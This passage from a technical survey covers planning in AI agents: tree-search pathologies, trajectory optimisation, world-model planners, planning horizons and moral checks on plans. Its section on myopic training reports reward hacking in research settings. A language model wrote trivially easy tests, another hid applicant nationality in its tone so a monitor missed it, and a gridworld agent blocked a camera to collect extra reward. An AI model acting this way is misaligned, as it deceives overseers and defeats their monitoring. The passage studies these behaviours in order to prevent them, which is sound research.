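where $X_i$ is the average return from that action so far, $m_i$ is how often the planner has tried it, and $m$ is the number of visits to the node. The square root is a bonus for actions the planner has rarely tried. Suppose the robot is at the junction again, with rewards scaled so that the medicine is worth 1 and the blanket 0.1. After 100 simulations, it has tried left 60 times with an average of 0.10, and right 40 times with an average of 0.05, because few random rollouts get as far as the patient who needs the medicine. Left scores $0.10 + 0.39 = 0.49$ and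 right scores $0.05 + 0.48 = 0.53$, so the next simulation goes right despite the lower average.

AlphaZero uses a similar rule, with the bonus $c P_i \sqrt{m}/(m_i + 1)$, where $c$ is a constant and $P_i$ is the probability that its neural network assigns to move $i$. The search therefore starts with the moves that have a high $P_i$.

*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarizes earlier work as showing that UCT finds the best action given unlimited time. However, the returns at a node change over time because the choices further down the tree change, and *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) points out that the original proof needs a concentration property that is unlikely to hold in general.

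Finding the best action can also take far longer than exhaustive search. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed an environment that shows this, and Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected the proof and extended it to AlphaZero's rule. At each of 25 steps, the agent can stop or continue. Stopping at once earns 0.96, stopping a step later earns 0.92, and so on down to 0, but an agent that continues 25 times earns 1. Almost every simulation that continues lowers the average for continuing, so the search keeps returning to stopping and rarely goes deeper.

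Breadth-first search, which goes through the tree level by level, would need about 34 million steps to find the best path. Orseau and Munos show that a variant of UCT needs more than $10^{100}$ simulations. AlphaZero's rule needs more than $10^{200}$ at a depth of only 20, assuming that the network rates both moves equally. These bounds don't apply to a planner that skips branches it has already fully searched, which is easy to do in this deterministic example.

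Such environments may be rare, but less extreme versions occur. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* cites work on "shallow traps" in games like chess, where the opponent can force a win within a few moves and UCT tends to misjudge the position. A high average over many simulations can hide one short path to a very bad outcome, which matters for an agent that must follow a rule on every path.

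### Optimising a sequence of actions

Robots often have continuous actions, such as the force on each joint, so a planner cannot branch on every action. Trajectory optimisation treats the whole sequence of actions as one object to improve. It looks for the actions $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h) + \gamma^H \tilde V(s_H)\Big],$$

where the value estimate $\tilde V$ for the last state is optional. In model predictive control, the agent solves this problem afresh at every step.

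A common way to search is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which Zhang and Li (2026) describe in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* The planner draws $N$ action sequences from a normal distribution, simulates and scores each one, keeps the best few, and fits a new distribution to them. After several rounds, it executes the average of the best sequences, although it has never scored that average.

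Planning takes $N \times H$ model calls per round. With the settings that Zhang and Li tested, 300 sequences and 30 rounds, a 5-step plan takes 45,000 model calls and a 20-step plan takes 180,000. At a million calls a second, the hospital robot would need 0.18 seconds for the 20-step plan. Halving the number of sequences would reduce this to 0.09 seconds, within the robot's 0.1-second limit. The number of calls grows only linearly with the horizon because the planner evaluates a fixed 9,000 sequences, out of about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ possible 20-step sequences.

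The best sequence may not be close to any of these 9,000. The robot has five discrete actions, so its version of CEM would adjust the probability of each action at each step. Suppose exactly one series of four moves takes it past the pharmacy to the patient. A random sequence has a 1 in 625 chance of starting with those moves, so there is a 62 percent chance that none of the 300 sequences in the first round does. In that case, the best sequences in the round all deliver the blanket, and later rounds sample mostly similar ones.

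### Planners that generate whole trajectories

A planner needs fewer samples if most of them are good. Some planners therefore use a diffusion model, a neural network that starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible trajectory remains. Much of the computation happens offline, while the network learns from earlier trajectories.

*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) combines such a network with search in a method called GTP. The planner generates up to 32 action sequences, scores them with a learned model and keeps the best. It then fixes one more action in each, partly scrambles the remaining actions with noise, and uses the network to restore them before scoring the sequences again. The paper compares GTP's speed on the same graphics processor with that of TD-MPC2, which samples sequences without a diffusion model, and SAC,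 a trained policy that doesn't plan.

| Method | Plan | Average time per action |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | none | 0.06 ms |
| TD-MPC2 | 3 steps | 17.19 ms |
| TD-MPC2 | 8 steps | 36.20 ms |
| GTP | 1 step | 1.02 ms |
| GTP | 4 steps | 21.20 ms |
| GTP | 8 steps | 34.25 ms |
| GTP without search | one generated 8-step sequence | 8.61 ms |

Planning 8 steps ahead takes about 570 times as long as using the SAC policy, but still takes well under 0.1 seconds. On a simulated task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, SAC succeeded in 3 percent of trials and GTP in 98 percent. After training, GTP no longer needed the search. Executing a single generated sequence succeeded in 99 percent of trials, because the network had learned to imitate the plans that the search found during training. Each training update took 157 ms, or 19 ms when GTP reused old plans, compared with 4 ms for TD-MPC2.

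Other generative planners vary widely in speed. The planner in *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (Balim, Li and Du, 2025) adds some noise to the previous plan and then denoises the result. With 10 denoising steps, this takes 58 ms per action and loses little performance. *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (2025) also refines earlier plans, and reports 11 times as many decisions per second as Diffuser, an earlier planner that generates each plan from scratch. *Keypoint-based Diffusion for Robotic Motion Planning on the NICOL Robot* (2025) measured 3.02 seconds per planning step for a robot arm, about a third of which was spent checking for collisions. That is too slow for a robot that has to keep its balance, though acceptable for an arm that can wait before it moves.

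A tight deadline can limit how many samples a planner uses and so worsen its performance. In *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026), a legged robot had 20 ms per decision. Planning took about 30 ms with 1,024 samples and 18.75 ms on average with 512. With 512 samples, the robot performed its task less well, and at five moments none of the samples was feasible. It had no collisions with either number of samples.

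### Compounding model error

The methods so far assume that the simulator is correct. A robot usually has to learn its model from data, and the model's errors compound because each prediction starts from the previously predicted state. Suppose each prediction increases the existing error by 20 percent and adds a new error of 0.01. The total error is 0.07 after 5 steps and 1.87 after 20. A longer plan can therefore be worse as well as take more computation.

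Several experiments from 2026 fit this account. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the horizon of its CEM planner and left the trained model unchanged. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, the return on three of them was 8.8 to 85.8 percent lower than at the default horizon of 6, while planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The paper attributes the loss to compounding error. But a longer action sequence is also harder to optimise with the same number of samples, and this experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

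GTP shows that the effect depends on the task. In two tasks, performance improved as the horizon increased to 4. Beyond that, it fell for a simulated running robot, whose contacts with the ground are hard to predict, but stayed level for an arm sliding an object. *VIGOR* (2026) compared horizons of 3, 5 and 10 on two tasks and found that longer horizons slowed learning, which it also attributes to compounding error.

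If the error builds up one prediction at a time, a model that predicts many steps at once should do better. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) trained such a model and tested it in TwoRoom, a simple environment where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. With goals 100 steps away, the success rate was 68 percent with this model and 36 percent with a one-step model. The comparison somewhat favors the new model, because the paper reports the best of three planners for each setting.

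### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A model that is accurate on average can still lead an optimiser to choose a bad plan, because the plan with the best predicted result among thousands of candidates is often one whose result the model overestimates. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that planners move towards action sequences unlike any in the training data, where predictions are poor. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds that this can happen with any kind of optimiser.

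Researchers have observed this effect in latent world models, which compress a camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how actions change it. The planner usually defines a plan's cost as the distance between the predicted final latent state and the latent state of a goal image. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) found that, in two tasks, the predicted cost of CEM's plan kept falling over successive rounds, while the true cost, measured in a simulator, stopped falling or rose.

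*When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) tests whether extra computation on a single decision improves the outcome in a task where a T-shaped block must be pushed into position. Chen replayed the same first ten commands in 8 scenes with 2 models, then let the planner update its next plan 4, 8 or 12 times, and kept everything afterwards the same. Out of 16 attempts at each setting, 9 succeeded with 4 updates, 8 with 8 updates and 7 with 12 updates. In one case, the plan after 4 updates had a predicted cost of 19.7 and succeeded, while the plan after 12 updates had a lower predicted cost of 10.3 and failed.

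Both lost successes came from the same scene, so the experiment shows that extra planning can do harm but gives little evidence of how often. Chen does not settle on a cause, but lists errors in the model and in the distance measure among the possibilities. In a separate comparison on 16 scenes, a conventional gradient-based optimiser solved 7 and took 218 seconds in total to plan and process images. LePlanner, a controller trained in advance, solved all 16 in under 6 seconds.

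More search often helps, however. Zhang and Li ran two released world models with a small search (5 rounds of 64 sequences) and a large one (30 rounds of 300). In the block-pushing task, a single plan from one model succeeded in 12.5 percent of episodes with the small search and 67.4 percent with the large one. In a maze, replanning after each step raised success from 77.1 to 91.0 percent.

But the score was a poor guide for choosing the final plan. After a small search in the maze, the last round contained a successful plan in 90.3 percent of episodes, yet the plan with the best score succeeded in only 56.2 percent. After the large search, the best-scored plan did no better than a random one from the last round (75.7 percent against 76.9 percent for the random plan), because the search had already moved most of the candidates close to the goal.

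Zhang and Li looked for the source of the bad rankings by replacing each predicted outcome with the real one and applying the same distance score. They measured how much worse the chosen plan was than the best available, on a scale where a random choice scores 1. In the maze, the gap fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so the bad rankings came from the predictions. In the block-pushing task, the gap fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so most of the problem would have remained even with a perfect model.

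### Scores that lead the planner astray

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) attributes failures over long distances to the score alone. In TwoRoom, a planner reached 94 percent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 percent of goals 100 steps away. The model's predictions did not seem to be the cause, because their error at 75 steps was only 19 percent of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never planned more than 25 steps ahead.

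However, the distance between latent states hardly increased once the agent was more than about 80 units from the goal, and it began to fall beyond about 120 units, so the planner could improve its score by moving away from the goal. Singh kept the same model but replaced the score with an estimate of the number of steps needed to get from one state to another, and success at 100 steps rose to 98 percent.

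This is strong evidence about that model, because only the score changed. It also makes compounding error a less convincing explanation for failures in TwoRoom generally, although *Beyond the Next Step* used a separately trained model and may have addressed a different weakness. With the original developers' model, which made larger prediction errors, Singh's learned score raised success only from 14 to 34 percent, while a simpler score based on the agent's estimated position reached 70 percent. Prediction errors can therefore limit how much a better score helps. Singh tested only one environment, with one training run per model.

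Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, removed model error by giving the planner a perfect simulator. Across 16 tasks with a simulated robot arm, the planner looked 5 steps ahead and chose the actions that brought it closest to a target. It succeeded in 92 percent of episodes when the target was 5 steps away and in 41 percent when the target was 20 steps away. With a learned model in place of the simulator, it succeeded in 40 percent of episodes at 20 steps. Making the learned predictor 81 times larger did not extend the distance over which it could guide the planner.

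They explain that the score assumes every good action moves the robot closer to its target. But a robot arm may first have to move around an object to grasp it, and the hospital robot may have to move away from a patient to fetch the medicine. If the plan ends before the robot gets closer to its target, the detour scores poorly.

Longer plans helped here, unlike in *HaM-World*. With a learned model and distant goals, looking 30 steps ahead instead of 5 raised the success rate from 30 to 47 percent with the same amount of computation, and to 52 percent with six times as much. The tasks probably explain the difference. A short plan gives useful guidance if rewards come at every step or a value estimate accounts for later rewards, but when the only guidance is a distant goal, a plan long enough to reach it can be worth some extra prediction error.

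Intermediate goals helped even more. When Alrasheed and colleagues gave the five-step planner goals from an expert demonstration, each five steps ahead, success rose to 76 percent. A robot in a new situation has no such demonstration, but it may be able to generate its own goals. *FF-JEPA* (2026) trained a network to generate such goals and reports that success on 75-step tasks rose from 3.52 to 91.80 percent.

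Intermediate goals also reduce the number of paths to consider. If the hospital robot splits its 20 steps into four stages of 5, an exhaustive search covers $4 \times 5^5 = 12{,}500$ action sequences instead of about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$. However, someone or something has to choose the intermediate goals, and if the best path doesn't pass through them, the robot can't find it.

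## What one-step rules save and what they lose

An agent saves the most computation by looking only one step ahead. For the hospital robot, this takes 10 operations per decision, one for each outcome of each action, while dynamic programming over 20 steps takes 2 million. The amount of reward the robot loses depends on the information it has about the states one step away.

### A nearly empty battery

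Suppose the robot's battery is about to run out. The robot can deliver a blanket for a reward of 1, after which it stands still and earns nothing more. Or it can charge, which earns nothing now but lets it collect a reward of 1 at every later step. A myopic rule compares 1 with 0 and delivers the blanket. Charging is worth

$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 9 at a discount factor of 0.9, 99 at 0.99 and 999 at 0.999. The myopic robot gets 1 in every case, so its loss has no upper limit even though no single reward exceeds 1. The same rule can also take the robot to a point where every remaining action breaks an ethical rule, which a later section covers.

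One-step lookahead with the exact value function $V^*$ makes the right choice. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a charged robot has a value of 10 and a dead one 0, so delivering the blanket scores $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$ and charging scores $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. This rule is optimal in any MDP because it picks the action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation.

However, dynamic programming must first compute these values, which takes 2 million operations. If the robot makes 10,000 decisions with the same table, this adds 200 operations to each decision. If the ward changes every hour, the robot can use each table for fewer decisions, so the saving is much smaller.

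The values don't have to be exact. In the battery example, the robot still charges if its estimates for both states are wrong by as much as 4.4, because the two options differ so much in value.

A purely myopic agent also has less to learn. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can pursue many different goals on request, including goals made up of $n$ subgoals in sequence. Suppose such an agent's success rate is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The paper proves that one can then work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

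$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

for a transition with probability $P$. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.11 with 50 subgoals and 0.05 with 200. An agent that does well over long horizons must therefore have learned an accurate model of its environment, whether or not its designers gave it one. For agents that only pursue goals they can reach in the next step, Richens and colleagues prove the opposite: even an optimal agent's choices need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. These theorems assume that the agent fully observes a finite environment. They also don't cover a robot that has learned to do only one task.

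### How much a value estimate guarantees

Most agents have only an approximate value function. Suppose an estimate $\tilde V$ is never off by more than $e$ in any state. An agent that looks $\ell$ steps ahead with a correct model, uses $\tilde V$ at the end and plans again after every step loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^{\ell} e}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best policy. The proof has three steps:

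1. Each step of exact lookahead multiplies the error in the estimate by at most $\gamma$. After $\ell$ steps, the score of each first action is off by at most $\gamma^\ell e$.
2. The agent may overrate a bad action by this amount and underrate the best one by the same amount. The action it picks can therefore be worse than the best by up to $2\gamma^\ell e$.
3. It can make such a mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted losses, $2\gamma^\ell e\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$, gives the bound.

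With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, the guarantee improves slowly with depth, but the number of action sequences grows quickly. The largest possible return is 10 if no reward exceeds 1.

| Steps of lookahead | Largest possible loss | The robot's action sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 25 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 0.70 | about 9.8 million |
| 20 | 0.24 | about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ |

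A better value estimate can achieve the same improvement. If training reduces $e$ from 0.1 to 0.039, one step of lookahead has the same guarantee as ten steps had before, and the robot still compares only five actions. Without any value estimate, $\tilde V$ is zero everywhere and can be off by 10, so the robot would need 45 steps of lookahead to guarantee a loss of at most 1.8. This reduction in lookahead is the main argument for putting computation into training when an agent has to act quickly.

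Dynamic programming would reduce the count in the ward, so the last column is realistic only for problems where states rarely repeat.

The bound is also loose. In the battery example, errors of 4.4 did no harm, but the formula allows for a loss of 79 when only 8 could be lost. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, looks for features of an environment that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. Some of these features depend only on the rewards and others only on the transitions. For instance, looking further ahead changes little if every action leads to similar states.

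Lookahead can also speed up training. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) analyses a method that improves a policy in rounds, using $h$ steps of lookahead in each. The gap to the optimal value is multiplied by $\gamma^h$ each round. At $\gamma = 0.9$, reducing the gap a hundredfold takes about 44 rounds with one step of lookahead and 5 rounds with ten. Each of those 5 rounds takes far more computation, though, because the method must compute ten-step lookahead values, for example by tree search.

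### The effective horizon

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks by trial and error, and its most common algorithms explore more or less at random. In the worst case, this takes exponentially many steps, yet it works on many benchmarks. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by showing that many of these tasks require very little lookahead. Their analysis uses a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which works as follows in a deterministic environment:

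1. At the first time step, it lists every sequence of $k$ actions.
2. It tries each sequence in $m$ episodes, acting at random after the $k$ actions until the episode ends.
3. It averages the $m$ returns for each sequence.
4. It fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average, then does the same at the next time step.

There are $H$ time steps, $A^k$ sequences at each, $m$ episodes per sequence and $H$ steps per episode, so GORP needs

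$$H^2 A^k m = H^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}$$

steps of experience. The effective horizon $H_{\text{eff}}$ is the smallest value of $k + \log_A m$ that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The total is then $H^2 A^{H_{\text{eff}}}$, compared with a worst case of about $H A^H / 2$. Suppose the corridors are never blocked and the robot can manage with $k = 1$ and $m = 25$. Its effective horizon is then $1 + \log_5 25 = 3$, and it needs 50,000 steps instead of about $10^{15}$.

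The junction is harder. With four steps left, a robot that goes right and then moves at random reaches the patient who needs medicine once in 125 attempts. Ignoring attempts in which the robot wanders back to the blanket, the average return is 0.08, less than the 1 it gets for the blanket. Fixing the first two moves raises the average to 0.4, and fixing the first three raises it to 2. GORP therefore needs $k = 3$, only one step less than an exhaustive search.

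The effective horizon depends on how the rewards are arranged. If only one action sequence earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the full horizon. If every correct action earns a reward, it is short and barely grows with the full horizon. It is just as short if the agent receives all those rewards at the end of the episode, because random rollouts continue to the end and include them. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with a worst case of about $10^{25}$. The two standard deep learning algorithms in the study, PPO and DQN, each solved the task in under 1.5 million steps.

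The simplest case is $k = 1$, where the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value under the random policy, meaning the expected return if it acts at random from then on. These Q-values can rank the actions correctly even when they are far too low, because a random player still tends to score more from a better position. Laidlaw and colleagues used their exact tables for 155 deterministic benchmark environments and found that this rule is optimal in 104 of them. They also ran PPO for five million steps in each environment.

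| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| It is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77 percent of the environments where the greedy rule is optimal and in 29 percent of the others. Where PPO succeeded, the effective horizon predicted how many steps it needed with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound and 0.26 for the bound of $S \times A \times H$. DQN's results predicted PPO's about as well (0.77). The effective-horizon bound was still typically off by a factor of 31, so the bound is better at ranking tasks by difficulty than at estimating training time.

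These results cover only deterministic environments with a small set of discrete actions, and the shortened episodes may leave out delayed consequences that a full-length game would contain. The researchers did run GORP on seven full-length Atari games, where it beat both PPO and DQN in two games and only one of them in three others. Calculating the effective horizon requires the full table of states, so an engineer usually can't find out in advance whether a new task has a short one. The theory also doesn't cover generalisation, an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar states.

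Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the work to random environments in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They added a 25 percent chance at every step that the agent repeats its previous action. In more than half of the 155 environments, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values still earned at least 95 percent of the optimal return. Many of the others needed only two to five steps of lookahead.

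GORP fails in such environments because it learns a fixed list of actions and has to return to exactly the same states. Its replacement, SQIRL, trains a neural network to predict the random policy's Q-values and then applies a few rounds of the Bellman equation to those predictions. SQIRL solved 85 percent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed.

The stochastic effective horizon is $k + \log_A(1/\Delta^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best and second-best action, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For an agent with five actions, $k = 1$ and a gap of 0.04, the horizon is 5. If the gap is half as large, the agent needs about four times as much data. One-step rules are therefore hard to learn when a good and a bad action look almost the same at first, as may well happen with actions whose harm appears much later.

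### Shorter horizons when the model is inaccurate

A longer horizon can lead to worse decisions because errors compound along a plan. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found another reason, which applies when an agent estimates its model from limited data. In their setup, the designer wants high returns at a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, such as 0.99, but the agent can plan with a smaller $\gamma$, which gives less weight to distant rewards.

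A smaller $\gamma$ can help by reducing overfitting. Suppose people block a corridor 20 percent of the time and the robot has tried it twice. There is a 64 percent chance that it was clear both times, in which case the robot's model shows it as always clear. A planner that compares many long routes will tend to choose one made up of corridors that happened to be clear when the robot tried them. A planner with a short horizon relies on fewer of these estimates at once.

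Jiang and colleagues make this precise by counting, for fixed rewards, the policies that would be optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. At $\gamma = 0$ there is only one, the myopic policy (if no two actions tie for the highest immediate reward). The set can only grow as $\gamma$ increases, and for $\gamma$ close enough to 1 it contains at least $A^{S-2}$ of the $A^S$ policies. A planner with a long horizon therefore has many more policies that it could fit to the errors in its data.

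They then prove a bound on the loss from planning with an estimated model. If the agent knows the rewards, which are non-negative and at most $R_{\max}$, and has seen $n$ outcomes of each action in each state, its loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

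with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies just described. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from errors in the model. It grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks as the agent collects more data. The best horizon is therefore usually somewhere in between, and it gets longer with more data.

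The formula is too loose for choosing a horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the factor in front of the square root is 20,000, although no policy can earn more than 100. The experiments are better evidence. The researchers generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, and estimated models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short trajectories. The loss was often smallest at a discount factor below the true 0.99, and the best setting moved closer to 0.99 with more data.

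An agent can also vary its horizon from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error*, a 2019 paper on model-based learning, describes an agent that learns to predict how much model error will accumulate around each state and plans further where the model is reliable. The paper reports that this agent learned considerably more efficiently than the baselines. The hospital robot could plan far ahead in an empty corridor at night and only a few steps ahead at visiting time.

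Frequent replanning also reduces the need for a long horizon. *HaM-World* points out that a planner that observes the real state after every action never needs accurate predictions 20 steps ahead. Each observation resets the prediction error, so the planner can control a machine for much longer than its horizon.

Better predictions from a model do not necessarily justify a longer planning horizon. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on identical episodes in TwoRoom. The version with the lowest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals. The paper suggests that accurate models may lead the planner to commit to extreme actions, but the versions also differed in how many past observations they used, and three versions are too few to separate the two explanations. Designers would do better to test several horizons on the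 real task than to infer the best one from prediction error.

### Myopia as a safety measure

A short horizon may also stop an agent from learning harmful plans. An agent reward hacks when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take a single action, such as flattering a user for a good rating. Others take several steps, none of which would earn a high reward alone. For example, the agent might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have detected. Overseers may not notice such a plan, particularly if the agent is more capable than they are.

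Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to prevent multi-step hacks by changing what training optimises. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the sum of all later rewards. MONA instead trains the agent to choose

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[ r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \big],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action will be later on. This has the same form as one-step lookahead, with the overseer's judgement in place of $\gamma \tilde V$. The agent can therefore still learn to charge its battery or fetch medicine, provided the overseer sees the point of it.

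The paper also proves that an ordinary agent can gain from controlling any later state or reward, while a MONA agent can gain only from controlling the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore has no reason to disable a sensor now to get a later reward, unless the overseer approves of disabling it. It may still have a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, using the same rewards for both training methods.

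In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It received one reward for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem, and another for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

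In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewritten text. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same. The MONA model made about as many correct decisions as possible without knowing the nationality.

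The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole for a reward of 1. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. The agent can earn 2 by first pushing a box in front of the camera and then getting both boxes into the hole. Each step subtracts only 0.01, so the detour still increases the total reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final results from the original project's released data for agents trained with PPO. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of episodes. The MONA agent never blocked it and completed the task as intended in 99.9 percent of episodes.

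These demonstrations are simple. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. They built each setting to contain a multi-step hack, so the results show that MONA can remove such a hack but don't measure how common these hacks are elsewhere. MONA also can't prevent hacks that take a single step, so the model in the programming task could still write code that just returns the expected answer for each test.

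Short-sighted training also does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models learn to predict one token at a time but produce coherent paragraphs. A model may also have acquired long-term aims in earlier training. MONA removes one incentive to pursue those aims, but a capable model might still pursue them.

### Who supplies the foresight

The main objection to MONA is that the overseer has to work out where actions lead instead of the agent. To rate every action perfectly, the overseer would need to know $Q^*$, which is the result of the planning that the agent was supposed to do. In the hospital, a nurse who spent 10 seconds rating each of the 5 actions in all 10,000 states would need 139 hours. A nurse who thought only three steps ahead would approve of delivering the blanket instead of the medicine.

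Defenders of myopic training reply that the overseer can be slow, because the ratings are only needed during training. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from prediction markets or whole research projects. The overseer also doesn't need to invent the plan, since it is often easier to judge an action than to think of it. But an agent can't learn from approval that an action is brilliant if the overseer thinks it is a mistake. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder and which an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned. The researchers accept this loss for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. For the systems of early 2025, they advised developers to monitor for reward hacking instead of using MONA.

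The hacks return when the overseer bases its approval on what an action actually leads to. In the loan task, the researchers based approval for the rewritten text on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the text's tone, because this led the frozen copy to more profitable decisions. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and rates every action by it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

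One compromise is to optimise over a few steps and use the overseer's approval for the rest. The bound $2\gamma^\ell e/(1-\gamma)$ shrinks as $\ell$ grows, so errors in the overseer's judgement matter less with a longer horizon. In Camera Dropbox, agents with noisier approval needed a longer horizon to perform well, but a longer horizon also made them more likely to discover that they could block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking, but the researchers could identify them only because they knew what the hack looked like.

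A trained model could approve actions in place of a human overseer, which would save the overseer's time. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with classifiers that predict whether an action belongs to the intended behaviour or to the hack. The best version never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes. The agents in this pilot trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so they may have had too little training. An agent that rarely completes its task also has few chances to hack it, so it is unclear whether learned approval would stay safe with full training.

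## The cost of judging whether a plan is morally permissible

An overseer who approves actions one at a time can misjudge the plan they belong to. Suppose the hospital robot can reach the pharmacy only by passing bed 2 and waking the patient there. Waking the patient counts as -1 and delivering the medicine as +10. A utilitarian who judged each action alone would forbid the robot to pass bed 2, although the whole plan totals +9. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) make this argument for judging whole plans in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, and work out how hard that judgement is under six ethical principles. Their checker is given a plan and only has to accept or reject it. The next section covers the search for a permissible plan.

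### A plan with moral values attached

Their formalism describes the world with variables that each have a finite number of possible values. A fact is a variable with a particular value, such as "the patient in bed 4 has the medicine". Each action has preconditions and effects, and an effect can depend on the state in which the agent acts. Some events happen by themselves at fixed times, such as a lift door closing at step 5. Nothing happens by chance, so a plan is a fixed list of actions that leads to exactly one final state. The robot example therefore assumes that nobody blocks a corridor.

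The designer then supplies a function $u$ that gives a number to every action and every fact. Negative numbers mark what is morally bad. The value of a plan's outcome is the sum over all facts $f$ that hold in the final state $s_n$:

$$u(s_n) = \sum_{f \text{ true in } s_n} u(f).$$

The values of actions and facts are independent, so a designer can mark lying as bad in itself even if all its effects are good.

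Only the final state enters the sum. To check a path-level constraint, such as the rule against keeping a patient waiting twice, the designer must therefore add a fact that becomes true at the second wait and stays true. This is state augmentation again, and Lindner and colleagues leave it to the designer. Their do-no-harm principle lets an agent cause harm that it repairs later in the plan, but a designer who objects can use the same method to add a permanent record of the harm.

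### Six principles and what it takes to check them

The paper tests its definitions on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can pull a lever that diverts the trolley to a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, the bystander can push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. In the model, pulling the lever is neutral and pushing the man is bad in itself.

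| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever? | Push the man? | Complexity of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions is bad in itself | Yes | No | Polynomial |
| Do no harm | every harm in the final state would remain whichever of the plan's actions the agent skipped | No | No | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm in the final state is a means to the goal | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
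| Double effect | no action is bad, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to it, and the outcome is positive overall | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
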